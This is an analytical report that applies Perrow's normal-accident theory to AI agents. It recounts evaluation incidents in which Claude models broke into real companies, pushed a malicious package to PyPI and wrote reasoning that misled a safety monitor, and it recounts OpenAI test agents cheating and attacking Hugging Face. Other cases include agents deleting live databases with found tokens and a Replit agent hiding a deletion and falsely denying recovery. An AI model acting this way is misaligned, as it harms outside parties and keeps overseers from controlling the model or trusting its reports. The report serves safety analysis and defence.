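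|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood, slowly changing technology | Yes | No. They know their models best, but cannot fully explain them and replace them often | No. They also depend on a supplier's changes |
| Stable staff | Partly. Carriers relied on training instead | Partly | Varies |
| Ample resources for training and checking | Mostly | Yes, if they choose to spend them this way | Rarely |
| Outside watchers who can demand changes | Yes | Partly | Mainly in regulated industries such as banking |
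| Safety ranked above output | Yes, at least in peacetime | Not consistently | Rarely |
| Repeated tasks with quick feedback | Yes | For some operations, less so for research | Yes for routine tasks, no for unusual ones |

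## How agents and systems interact in unplanned ways

Some companies are connecting their AI agents without planning to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) talked to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government. They found that companies rarely connect their agents on purpose, but have many separate agents that may come across each other's work in shared documents, calendars and code. A diagram of the company's software is unlikely to show these connections, because nobody designed them.

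### Sources of complexity

Perrow counted components that serve several others as a sign of interactive complexity, and agents often share such components. Suppose the online shop adds one agent to answer customers' emails and another to reorder stock, and lets both use the bug-fixing agent's password. If one agent makes so many requests that the database temporarily refuses that account, the other two also stop working, and the cause doesn't appear in their own records. If an order disappears, the log shows only the shared account, so the owner cannot tell which agent deleted it. Reid and colleagues list shared credentials among the ways an organization loses track of who answers for an agent's actions. Any tool that several agents share links them in a similar way. A cache, for example, keeps copies of recently used files so that programs need not fetch them again, and one damaged copy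 can reach every agent that uses the cache.

Instructions that describe the environment wrongly are harder to spot. An agent learns about its surroundings only from its prompt, which is the set of instructions it starts with, and from what its tools return. If the shop's owner writes in the prompt that the agent is working on a test copy, but the settings file points to the live database, the agent can damage live data with commands that would be sensible on a test copy. Operators at Three Mile Island had the same problem when their instruments showed that a valve was closed while it was open.

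Agents also read each other's output and often fail to question it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that found the file then treated it as proof that the list was real. The four spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each wasted more than eight hours before somebody stopped them. Both errors were trivial, and either would have been easy to correct without the other.

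Using models from different companies did not prevent this. In general, it may help less than expected, since models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues that compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

Boundaries between firms make these problems worse. Each firm can usually log and monitor only its own systems, so neither can trace an error from one firm to the other. Two firms may exchange the same form but interpret "deadline" or "authorized" differently, and since each firm's agent acts correctly on its own interpretation, neither firm sees anything wrong. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers: one organization governs every agent, several organizations follow shared rules, or agents interact with unknown parties on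 the open internet under no common authority. They warn that a company can easily put itself in the wrong tier. The online shop may think it controls every agent in its system, but if a customer sends their own agent to argue about a refund, the shop's email agent is dealing with an agent that the shop did not choose and cannot inspect.

### How many links are possible

Nobody can review every possible connection in a large group of agents, because doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Each of *n* agents could affect *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs when each pair is counted once. Three agents make 3 pairs, and a person can think about each of them. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, and 1,200 agents make 719,400.

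The formula gives an upper limit on the number of interacting pairs of agents, and in a well-separated system most pairs never interact. But it leaves out the databases, tools and people that agents also affect. The online shop has three agents and twelve other programs, so it has 15 parts and 105 possible pairs. The formula also leaves out combinations of three or more, which matter in Perrow's theory because the accidents he describes often involve several failures at once. Among 1,200 agents there are about 287 million possible groups of three.

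A shared component can turn many possible links between agents into real ones with few connections. Connecting 1,200 agents to one file store takes only 1,200 connections, all of which the designers know about and probably consider harmless. But if the agents can leave traces in the store that others can read, all 719,400 pairs of agents are linked.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, roughly 1,200 of them made contact through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had been looking for ways to cheat because an oversight in the test had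 made their tasks impossible. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats many supposedly independent safeguards at once, because the agents' isolated environments all used the same store.

### Agents look for other routes

The calculation understates the problem because it treats an agent as one more part, like a pump or a valve. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. Engineers can list these faults, estimate how often each occurs and work out how each would affect neighbouring parts. But when an agent's first approach fails, it tries others, and it may use any tool, password or connection it can reach, including ones its designers had forgotten or never knew about. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate risk factor because the set of things an agent can do may grow while it is running, beyond what the organization approved at the start.

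Perrow expected the accidents he described to be rare because they require two unrelated faults to occur together. Accidents depend less on coincidence when an agent is searching for ways to complete its task. An unintended internet connection may do no harm for years on a machine that runs a fixed program, because the program isn't written to use it. An agent that is stuck on its task may find the connection within hours and use it. The harder the task, the more routes the agent tries, so a fault that makes the task impossible also makes every other fault in the environment more dangerous.

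Agents improvise, which makes them more like the operators in a control room than the equipment. The Berkeley researchers admired operators for this. An agent that works around a missing file or a crashed program often saves somebody an hour's work. Organizations buy agents largely for this ability, so they cannot simply remove it, and it's hard to write down in advance which workarounds are welcome.

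### Anthropic's incidents of July 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes the findings. In each of the six harmful test runs mentioned earlier, a Claude model had reached the internet and then broken into the real systems of an outside organization. Four runs hit the same company, so the six runs amount to three incidents.

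All of them happened in "capture the flag" exercises, a standard way to measure hacking skill. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, had built the environments, and they were supposed to have no connection to the outside world. Several things went wrong or were missing, and few of them look serious alone:

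| Condition | Why it would have done little harm alone |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | A check of the connection before the test would have exposed it |
| The test machines had an open internet connection | A model with clear limits on its targets might not have used it |
| Anthropic's prompt denied that there was any connection and set no limits on where to look for the flag | In a sealed environment the denial is true and the limits are unnecessary |
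| A fictional company had the same name as a real one with a website | In a sealed environment nobody can reach the real company |
| Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it puts on its products | This is normal in such tests, which measure what a model can do, and is safe if nothing can get out |
| Nobody watched the logs as the tests ran | Watching matters only when something else has failed |

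The conditions combined because the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, could not get what it needed from the fictional company, so it searched more widely and found the real one over an internet connection that was not supposed to exist. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, so a website with the right name looked like part of the exercise. The product safeguards would have blocked the attack, but they were off, and nobody was watching. The model broke into the real company's systems in four runs, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

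Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, followed a lead in the fictional company's documents to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, which belonged to a security company, leaked a password that the model used to get further into that company's systems. Mythos 5 had never targeted the company and had no information that it existed. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one organization's application.

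The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then found reasons to dismiss this concern. One was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged, although the year was in fact 2026. The research model eventually recognized that it had broken into a real company's system and stopped without prompting.

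Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their makers intend. The models had a false description of their environment and, on the whole, acted reasonably on it. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped. It said it would fix its side as though it alone were responsible. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026), so the public account of a misunderstanding between the two firms comes mostly from Anthropic.

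### The September reassessment

Six weeks later Anthropic published a much longer analysis that changed the verdict and added a fourth incident, which the July search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration had broken the command for doing so. It tried to end the task seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine. This brings the count of harmful runs to seven. It also shows that the previous section calculated its failure rate from an incomplete total, because the 141,006 runs did not include every run with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further incidents as bad as these.

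The new analysis identified two faults in the models. One is what Anthropic calls "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly identified the system as real in about 1 percent of its steps. The same model could interpret the evidence correctly, but not after it had committed to a plan.

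Anthropic then reran the agent's decision many times with one fact changed and observed what happened. Investigators of industrial accidents can't do this with a human operator.

| Model | Change to the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It admitted the possibility more often but acted much the same |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
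| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before the action | It stopped in 90 percent of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40 percent |
| Research model | None, starting from the point where it had originally stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5 percent |
| Research model | Permission to give up if the environment failed, given just after it lost its target | It gave up within four turns every time |
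| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a long-established business | It still acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | This fell from 69 to 23 percent, nearly all of it just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | It stopped every time |

The research model's result makes the July report much less reassuring. The model's decision to stop may have been lucky. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50 percent chance of stopping. If continuing once made it much more likely to continue again, it might not have stopped at all. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

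Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at the real company as well as reading data. Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address, which is hard to mistake for part of a hacking exercise. An agent can also affect a safeguard that reads its explanations. Mythos 5 insisted in writing that everything was simulated, and this could mislead other machines. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, built on a Claude model, on the record of the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. It flagged about half when Mythos 5's reasoning was removed from the record.

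These experiments are limited because the replays begin mid-run, when the model has already been misbehaving for some time, and because other AI models did much of the grading. Anthropic also looked for signs in the models' internal activity that they privately doubted the simulation, and regards the results as only weakly suggestive. But the main finding, that Mythos 5 ignored evidence it could understand, rests on a simpler comparison. A different incident offers similar evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had provided the internet access deliberately, so a mistaken connection cannot be the explanation.

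Perrow would probably have been suspicious of this change of emphasis. He spent much of his career objecting to investigators who blamed operators for the faults of a system, and the September analysis moves some blame from the test environment to the model operating in it. The replays support both sides. Stronger evidence that its environment was real did not change what Mythos 5 did, which is a fault in the model as operator. But the models behaved very differently when they had a reminder of scope at the right moment or a working way to give up, and both are features of the system that people built around the models.

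### Normal accident or preventable lapse?

The three questions from Perrow's theory can now be put to these incidents. Was there more than one failure? Clearly there was.

It is harder to say whether the failures interacted in a way that people did not foresee and could not understand at the time, but the best case for a normal accident rests on this point. Neither firm knew about the open connection. Nobody at Irregular could reasonably have been expected to foresee that a fictional company's name, a denial in the prompt and a difficult puzzle would together lead a model to attack a real business. The four incidents also had four different causes: a shared name, a lead in a document, a target machine that shut itself down after 24 hours, and a clash of network addresses. Fixing any one of these would have left the other three. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed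 anything. Anthropic admits that it had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, and it expects that other gaps remain. This is very much what Perrow meant by combinations that no training covers.

On the other hand, all four incidents needed the open connection, which a routine check before the first test could have found. Anthropic itself lists the missing precautions: testing every route to the internet, watching the logs live, and reading more of the records afterwards. Nobody understood what was happening at the time, but this is weak evidence that nobody could have. When Anthropic eventually looked, it found suspicious records on the first day and all three of the original incidents by the second. The operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments and still could not understand what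 was happening, whereas in Anthropic's case nobody was watching the logs live.

The third question is whether tight coupling prevented recovery. I think it did not, because each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

A person watching the logs would have had most of a working day, and often longer, to step in. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. Only the last stage was fast, as 15 systems installed the package before PyPI removed it within an hour.

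By the strict test, these were not normal accidents, because checking the connection would have prevented them. The system was still complex enough that this one lapse, an open connection, led to four different break-ins. A follower of Perrow could fairly reply that the check is obvious only in hindsight and that the next accident will need a different one, but that argument is about future accidents.

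### What studies of agent failures have found

Single incidents cannot show which failures are common. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected the largest sample so far, 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 public software projects for building or running agents. They read a random sample of 385, drawn in proportion to the types of project, and identified 34 types of fault. These fall into four broad groups that follow the parts of an agent system, such as the reasoning loop, the connection to tools and the environment the software runs in.

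The leading causes are mundane. In 28.0 percent of cases, the data wasn't structured the way the receiving program required. In another 21.9 percent, outside software that the project relied on had changed. Both are failures in how parts connect, often between a language model, whose output varies, and an ordinary program that accepts only one format. Shah and colleagues also found that weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the cause, making simple mistakes hard to diagnose. This is a modest form of the problem Perrow described, in which people have to infer a system's state from indirect signs.

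The study provides little evidence about accidents, however. It includes only problems that had already been reported and resolved, and 234 of the 385 came from frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build agents, while 37 came from finished applications. For their statistical analysis, Shah and colleagues gave each fault one type, one symptom and one root cause, so that analysis could not identify accidents with several causes. Of the 145 practitioners they surveyed, 83.8 percent said the list covered the faults they had encountered, but some asked for more on coordination between agents, where one would expect unplanned interactions.

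Reid and colleagues describe two families of failure among agents within one organization. The first is miscoordination, in which agents misunderstand each other when they hand over work. The second is propagation, in which an error, a false consensus, an invented fact like the contact list, or one person's private data spreads from agent to agent. For agents from several organizations, they add failures that arise from conflicting interests and failures of the shared market or infrastructure in which the agents operate. Separate categories cover the people in charge, who may be unable to tell which agent caused an outcome, who authorized it, or what the agents are doing.

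Reid and colleagues describe what can go wrong, drawing on published research and conversations with industry, but they have no sample of failures from which to calculate how often each kind occurs. The closest they come to a rate is a study they cite by Cemri and colleagues, in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents misunderstanding one another or withholding information. Reid and colleagues say that data on real failures remain scarce because public databases collect mainly the dramatic cases and companies have reasons not to disclose the rest. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, which found that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent fails and that interactions between agents add further risks.

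### Reducing the complexity

An organization can avoid some of these interactions by not using an agent. If the online shop's stock orders follow the same five steps every week, a fixed program can carry out those steps and no others, perhaps with a language model to read the suppliers' emails. Reid and colleagues recommend considering this option first. Many of the companies they consulted already tightly restrict customer-facing agents. A typical system passes each query once, with its full history, to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time. Such a system is much closer to Perrow's assembly line than to his nuclear plant. It is also less flexible, because an agent with a narrow job can solve only the problems that somebody anticipated.

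Where agents are worth having, having them share less removes links between them. Each can have its own password, its own copy of the files it changes and its own store of software. This costs money and adds maintenance, and a company that neglects the copies may replace the old faults with new ones. Some systems need agents to share, as when one hands work to another. For these handoffs, Reid and colleagues advise using a fixed form instead of free text. In their example, a travel agent that receives a form with the departure airport left blank stops and asks for it. If it receives a friendly paragraph that omits the airport, it guesses and books a flight from the wrong city.

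Narrower permissions limit what agents can do through the remaining links. The shop's email agent needs to read orders but not delete them. When one agent delegates a task to another, it should pass on only the authority that task requires, and the receiving agent should not treat the request as proof that somebody approved it.

Organizations tend to think less about whether a task can be done. Both the Hugging Face attack and the January incident at Anthropic followed impossible tasks, and the research model began its search after its target had disappeared. An organization cannot guarantee that every task has a solution, but it can give its agents an acceptable way to fail and make sure that it works. Permission to stop was enough for the research model in every replay that began soon after the target vanished. When the offer came later, while the model was already debating whether the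 internet was real, it accepted within ten turns in only 40 percent of replays.

Stating the scope takes even less work. None of the four prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept the July models off the internet. But the effect of the reminder on Mythos 5 fell from 90 to 40 percent after three turns of the model's own work, and these runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions. A limit in the prompt can lose its effect as the agent works, so the shop should also set it in the permissions of the agent's account.

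## How fast an agent's error becomes a loss

Anthropic's models worked for hours before they broke into other organizations' systems, so a person watching the logs could have stopped them. At ordinary companies, agents have deleted months of data in seconds. The errors behind these accidents were mostly small, but they caused large losses because the systems were what Perrow called tightly coupled.

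When an organization runs agents, coupling depends on four properties. Speed is how much an agent can do before a person notices. Irreversibility is how hard it is to restore what the agent changed. Breadth of permission is how much the agent can reach with the passwords it holds or can find, which sets an upper limit on the loss. Slack is the time between the agent's decision and its effect, when someone can still cancel the action. The online shop that lost its customers' orders had too much speed, irreversibility, and breadth of permission, and no slack.

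### Four losses

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he wanted a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. Lemkin then ordered a freeze, which Tom's Hardware quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, it could do this because Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app. Nothing locked the database, so the freeze was evidently only an instruction.

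By SaaStr's own account, the agent then tried to hide the deletion and claimed that recovery was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed it, although The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide already described how to restore an app and its database to an earlier state. The data was recovered. Heise online puts the loss at about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says Lemkin had spent 100 hours building before the deletion, so the real loss was probably smaller.

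PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In Crane's account, an agent from the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a password did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It used a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. The database was gone nine seconds after the agent sent a single command.

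The volume's backups also disappeared, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything. Its head of solutions, Abdelwahab, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on its screens.

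Crane wrote before the recovery, so reports based on that account alone make the loss sound permanent. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the data was recovered two days after the deletion, but wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Mallett also gives a 30-hour outage, but Crane used that figure for how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then, Crane wrote, the rental companies were working again from the old copy.

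In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked for eleven repairs to a program that analysed stock options and told the agent to work only on copies. The first ten repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding the "mirror", a test copy of the project.

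Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script could not update the mirror, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script followed the links and deleted what it found. Of its 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 were in the mirror. It also destroyed much of the project's local history in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent did not tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished. None of the accounts mentions a recovery.

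The most widely shared of the four stories probably did not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to the server that held a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the season. Örn (2026) relays the claim in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. It came from unnamed sources and did not include the agent's task. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026) pointed out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this did not quite rule out AI. TV4's investigation then found that no AI was involved, Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November to 2027.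 If TV4 is right, one person's mistake did as much damage as people had readily believed an agent did.

The four properties played different parts in each case:

| | Speed | Permission | Slack | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not reported | One database for testing and live use | None, since the freeze was only an instruction | Low, though the agent claimed otherwise |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds, one command | A token for web addresses could delete live data | None by the route the agent used | High for PocketOS, until Railway found a copy |
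| 48,000 files | 103 seconds | The live project, through 614 links | None | High, as the local history went too |
| Television season | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently none | Partial, as the raw footage survived |

### Too fast to stop by hand

The script deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. If the developer had noticed the first wrong deletion and stopped the script 30 seconds later, about 14,000 files would already have been gone. To lose fewer than 100, the developer would have had to react in about a fifth of a second. This calculation assumes a steady rate. It also assumes that the developer would notice the first wrong deletion, which is optimistic because the agent was supposed to be deleting files and a wrong deletion might not have looked wrong.

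More generally, suppose an agent destroys *r* items per second and somebody takes *t* seconds to notice and stop it. If the agent can reach *M* items in total, the loss is

*L* = min(*M*, *r* × *t*)

Faster detection reduces the loss only while *r* × *t* is smaller than *M*. The developer had 103 seconds in which detection could reduce the loss. Crane had no such period, because a single command deleted the whole volume, including the database, at once.

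A delay before deletion becomes final changes this result. If the system keeps deleted items for 24 hours, anyone who notices within that time can restore all of them, however fast the agent worked. The developer would have had more than 800 times as long to react as the deletion took. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, well within that window. Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion. But the agent had sent its command through the API, the interface for programs, which gave them no time to undo it.

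### Simple failures with large costs

None of these accidents meets all three parts of Perrow's test, although PocketOS comes close. The Replit accident involved two failures, an agent that disobeyed and a database with two uses, but anyone who knew the database was shared could have predicted the result, and the data was recoverable. The loss of the television season appears to have combined a mistaken deletion with a broken backup, which was unlucky but easy to understand.

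The junctions are more like the hidden connections that worried Perrow, since a person looking at the mirror would have seen ordinary folders. But programmers know the hazard of deleting through links, and a script can check for links before it deletes anything. The developer also reconstructed what had happened. The accident therefore doesn't really meet the second condition, but it does meet the third, because coupling prevented recovery.

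At PocketOS, a mismatched password, a forgotten token, the token's unexpected powers, a command with no delay and backups in the wrong place combined to cause the loss. Crane did not foresee this, and Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible." But Railway's documentation already warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told that customer that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So at least some people at Railway understood the most important part of the hazard. This fits Kroll and colleagues' argument about known hazards better than Perrow's about surprise.

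In Perrow's table, these accidents belong with the dam, whose failures are easy to understand and hard to stop. That is fairly good news for an ordinary company, because it can check for such faults in advance by listing the commands that would destroy something irreplaceable, finding out which accounts can give them, and trying to restore a backup. Four cases cannot show how common simple failures are, though, especially since a vanished database makes a better news story than a confusing week in which several agents misled one another. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells security software, and the count doesn't show how often agents cause damage.

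### Ways to loosen the coupling

Railway responded by extending its 48-hour deletion delay to its API. With delayed deletion, the system hides an item at once but destroys it only when the delay ends. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The main drawback is the extra storage. If the online shop deletes 2 gigabytes a day and holds the deleted data for two days, it needs 4 extra gigabytes. The shop also keeps personal data a little longer than customers who ask for its removal might expect.

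The delay fails if nobody notices the deletion in time or if the agent can permanently delete the held data itself. It also has to cover every way of destroying data. A hold on deleted volumes doesn't help if an agent keeps the volume but overwrites each order in it with a blank. Windows has had a simple form of delayed deletion, the recycle bin, for decades, but scripts normally bypass it. The recycle bin and Railway's old dashboard window both protected people who delete things by clicking, but agents mostly send commands.

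Backups protect against overwriting as well as deletion. Their frequency determines how much work is at risk. A shop that copies its orders every night loses at most a day of them, but the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. Backups are useful only if the agent cannot reach them, so they need to be in a separate account, preferably with a separate provider. The Git history of the 48,000 files was in the same project folder as the files, so one script damaged both. Backups require storage and staff time, mostly for rehearsing restoration, and they create another store of customer data to protect. They can also stop working without anyone noticing, as TV4's account of the lost season suggests.

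An organization can also keep the agent away from the live system by giving it a copy to work on. Replit did this after Lemkin's accident. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now use a development database, and a published app has a separate one. The organization must then maintain both systems, keep them similar enough for tests on the copy to be useful, and eventually transfer the changes to the live one. The copy protects the original only if the agent cannot reach the original from it. PocketOS and the developer with the mirror both had copies already, but their agents destroyed the originals while working on the copies, one through a token and the other through links.

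Rate limits slow an agent enough for people to react. If the developer's computer had allowed only 100 deletions a minute, a person who reacted within 30 seconds would have lost at most 50 files, and the whole accident would have taken over nine hours. But the legitimate part of the job, deleting the 7,332 files in the old mirror, would have taken 73 minutes. A cap instead lets the agent work at full speed and stops it after a fixed number of deletions. A cap of 10,000 would have allowed the legitimate job and limited the loss to between 2,668 and 10,000 live files, depending on the order in which the script deleted files. Neither kind of limit would have helped PocketOS, where a single deletion caused the loss.

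With staged changes, an agent's action has no effect until somebody releases it. Railway collects proposed changes to a project and shows them for review. This safeguard worked in May 2026, although the customer thought the data had been deleted. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) describes how Railway's own agent suspected that a volume was damaged, replaced it with an empty one, and suggested restoring a backup that the customer did not have. Railway's automated reply said the deletion had never taken effect, because the screenshots showed both changes as discarded. The agent was wrong about the damage, as Replit's agent had been about recovery, so it is worth checking the system itself before believing an agent's account of what it did.

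A company can also release a change to a few customers first. If the shop shows its new checkout page to one customer in a hundred, a fault affects only that one percent until the shop undoes the change. Going back to an earlier version is called rollback, and it can remove good changes along with bad ones. Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including changes to the database. If the shop discovers at three o'clock that something went wrong at noon and rolls everything back to noon, it loses three hours of orders.

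Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what an agent can reach. A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in an old file. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest to get. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted to a workspace, a project or an environment, which limits where a token works but not necessarily what it can do there. PocketOS presumably needed its token to manage the web addresses of its live system. A token restricted to that system might still have been able to delete the live database, unless Railway also restricted it by type of action.

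Narrow credentials take work to set up, and they interrupt the agent's work when one expires or turns out to be too narrow. These interruptions can be risky, since the PocketOS agent went looking for another token after a password failed. A company that tightens its agents' permissions should first remove any stray tokens the agents could find. It should also enforce the limits in software. Crane had project rules against running destructive commands unless somebody asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane concluded. Claude Code can confine an agent's commands to chosen folders, but Antipov notes that this feature does not work on Windows without an additional Linux component.

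### Whether the remedies add complexity

Maas's objection that extra safeguards add parts that can fail applies to all these remedies. They might replace tight coupling with interactive complexity, and recent accidents include examples of this. The developer's mirror was a safeguard meant to keep experiments away from the live files, but the links inside it carried the deletion to those files. Before April, Railway's 48-hour window meant that the same action had two consequences depending on how someone requested it.

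Two further accidents happened during safety work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo its error. In the other, Claude erased a 700-gigabyte home directory while a developer was testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that one of Anthropic's safety measures had automatically switched the agent to a different model beforehand, which may have contributed.

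Software teams keep frequent failures small by reversing them quickly. Many release changes several times a day, expect some to fail, and undo those within minutes. Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 changes a month and 10 of them are faulty. If each takes five minutes to roll back, fixing them takes 50 minutes a month. If an employee has to repair each one by hand in four hours, it takes 40 hours. To match the 50 minutes without rollback, the shop would have to reduce its faults from 10 a month to about one every five months, which would be hard to achieve with better prompts or a better model.

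Reversal also works on failures that nobody yet understands, like those in the accidents Perrow described. If the shop's owner can restore yesterday's version, the investigation can wait. Frequent small failures also give the staff practice at recovery, although people who are used to undoing mistakes may become careless with the few actions they can't undo.

For data that an organization holds itself, the reply is more convincing than the objection. A delay adds very little to a system, and it protects against combinations of failures that nobody has thought of. The objection applies mainly where a remedy shares links or passwords with whatever it protects, because then one error can defeat both. The objection is also a reason to prefer a few simple remedies that cover every route over many remedies that each cover one route.

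### What cannot be undone

Some of an agent's actions have effects outside the organization that it can't undo by restoring an earlier version. The organization can still build in slack before such an action, but afterwards it can usually only compensate for the harm.

| Action | Slack beforehand | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Hold payments for a few hours and cap the amounts | Ask the recipient to send the money back |
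| Message | Keep it in the outbox for a few minutes | Send a correction |
| Publication of data | Release it to a small internal group first | Delete the original, though copies may survive |
| Physical action | Limit speed and force so that a person can step in | Repair the damage, if that is possible |

The remedy often repairs less of the harm than it appears to. Fifteen systems had installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package before the registry removed it. A company can't change a customer's leaked medical history the way it can change a leaked password. Restoring data also doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. Railway recovered the data too late to help the people who had arrived on Saturday to collect their cars.

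Restoring a system can even create a mismatch between its records and the outside world. After Crane restored the old copy, PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its database, but Stripe, which handled its payments, was still billing them. Crane expected the correction to take weeks. The shop would face the same problem if it rolled back its orders after sending the parcels.

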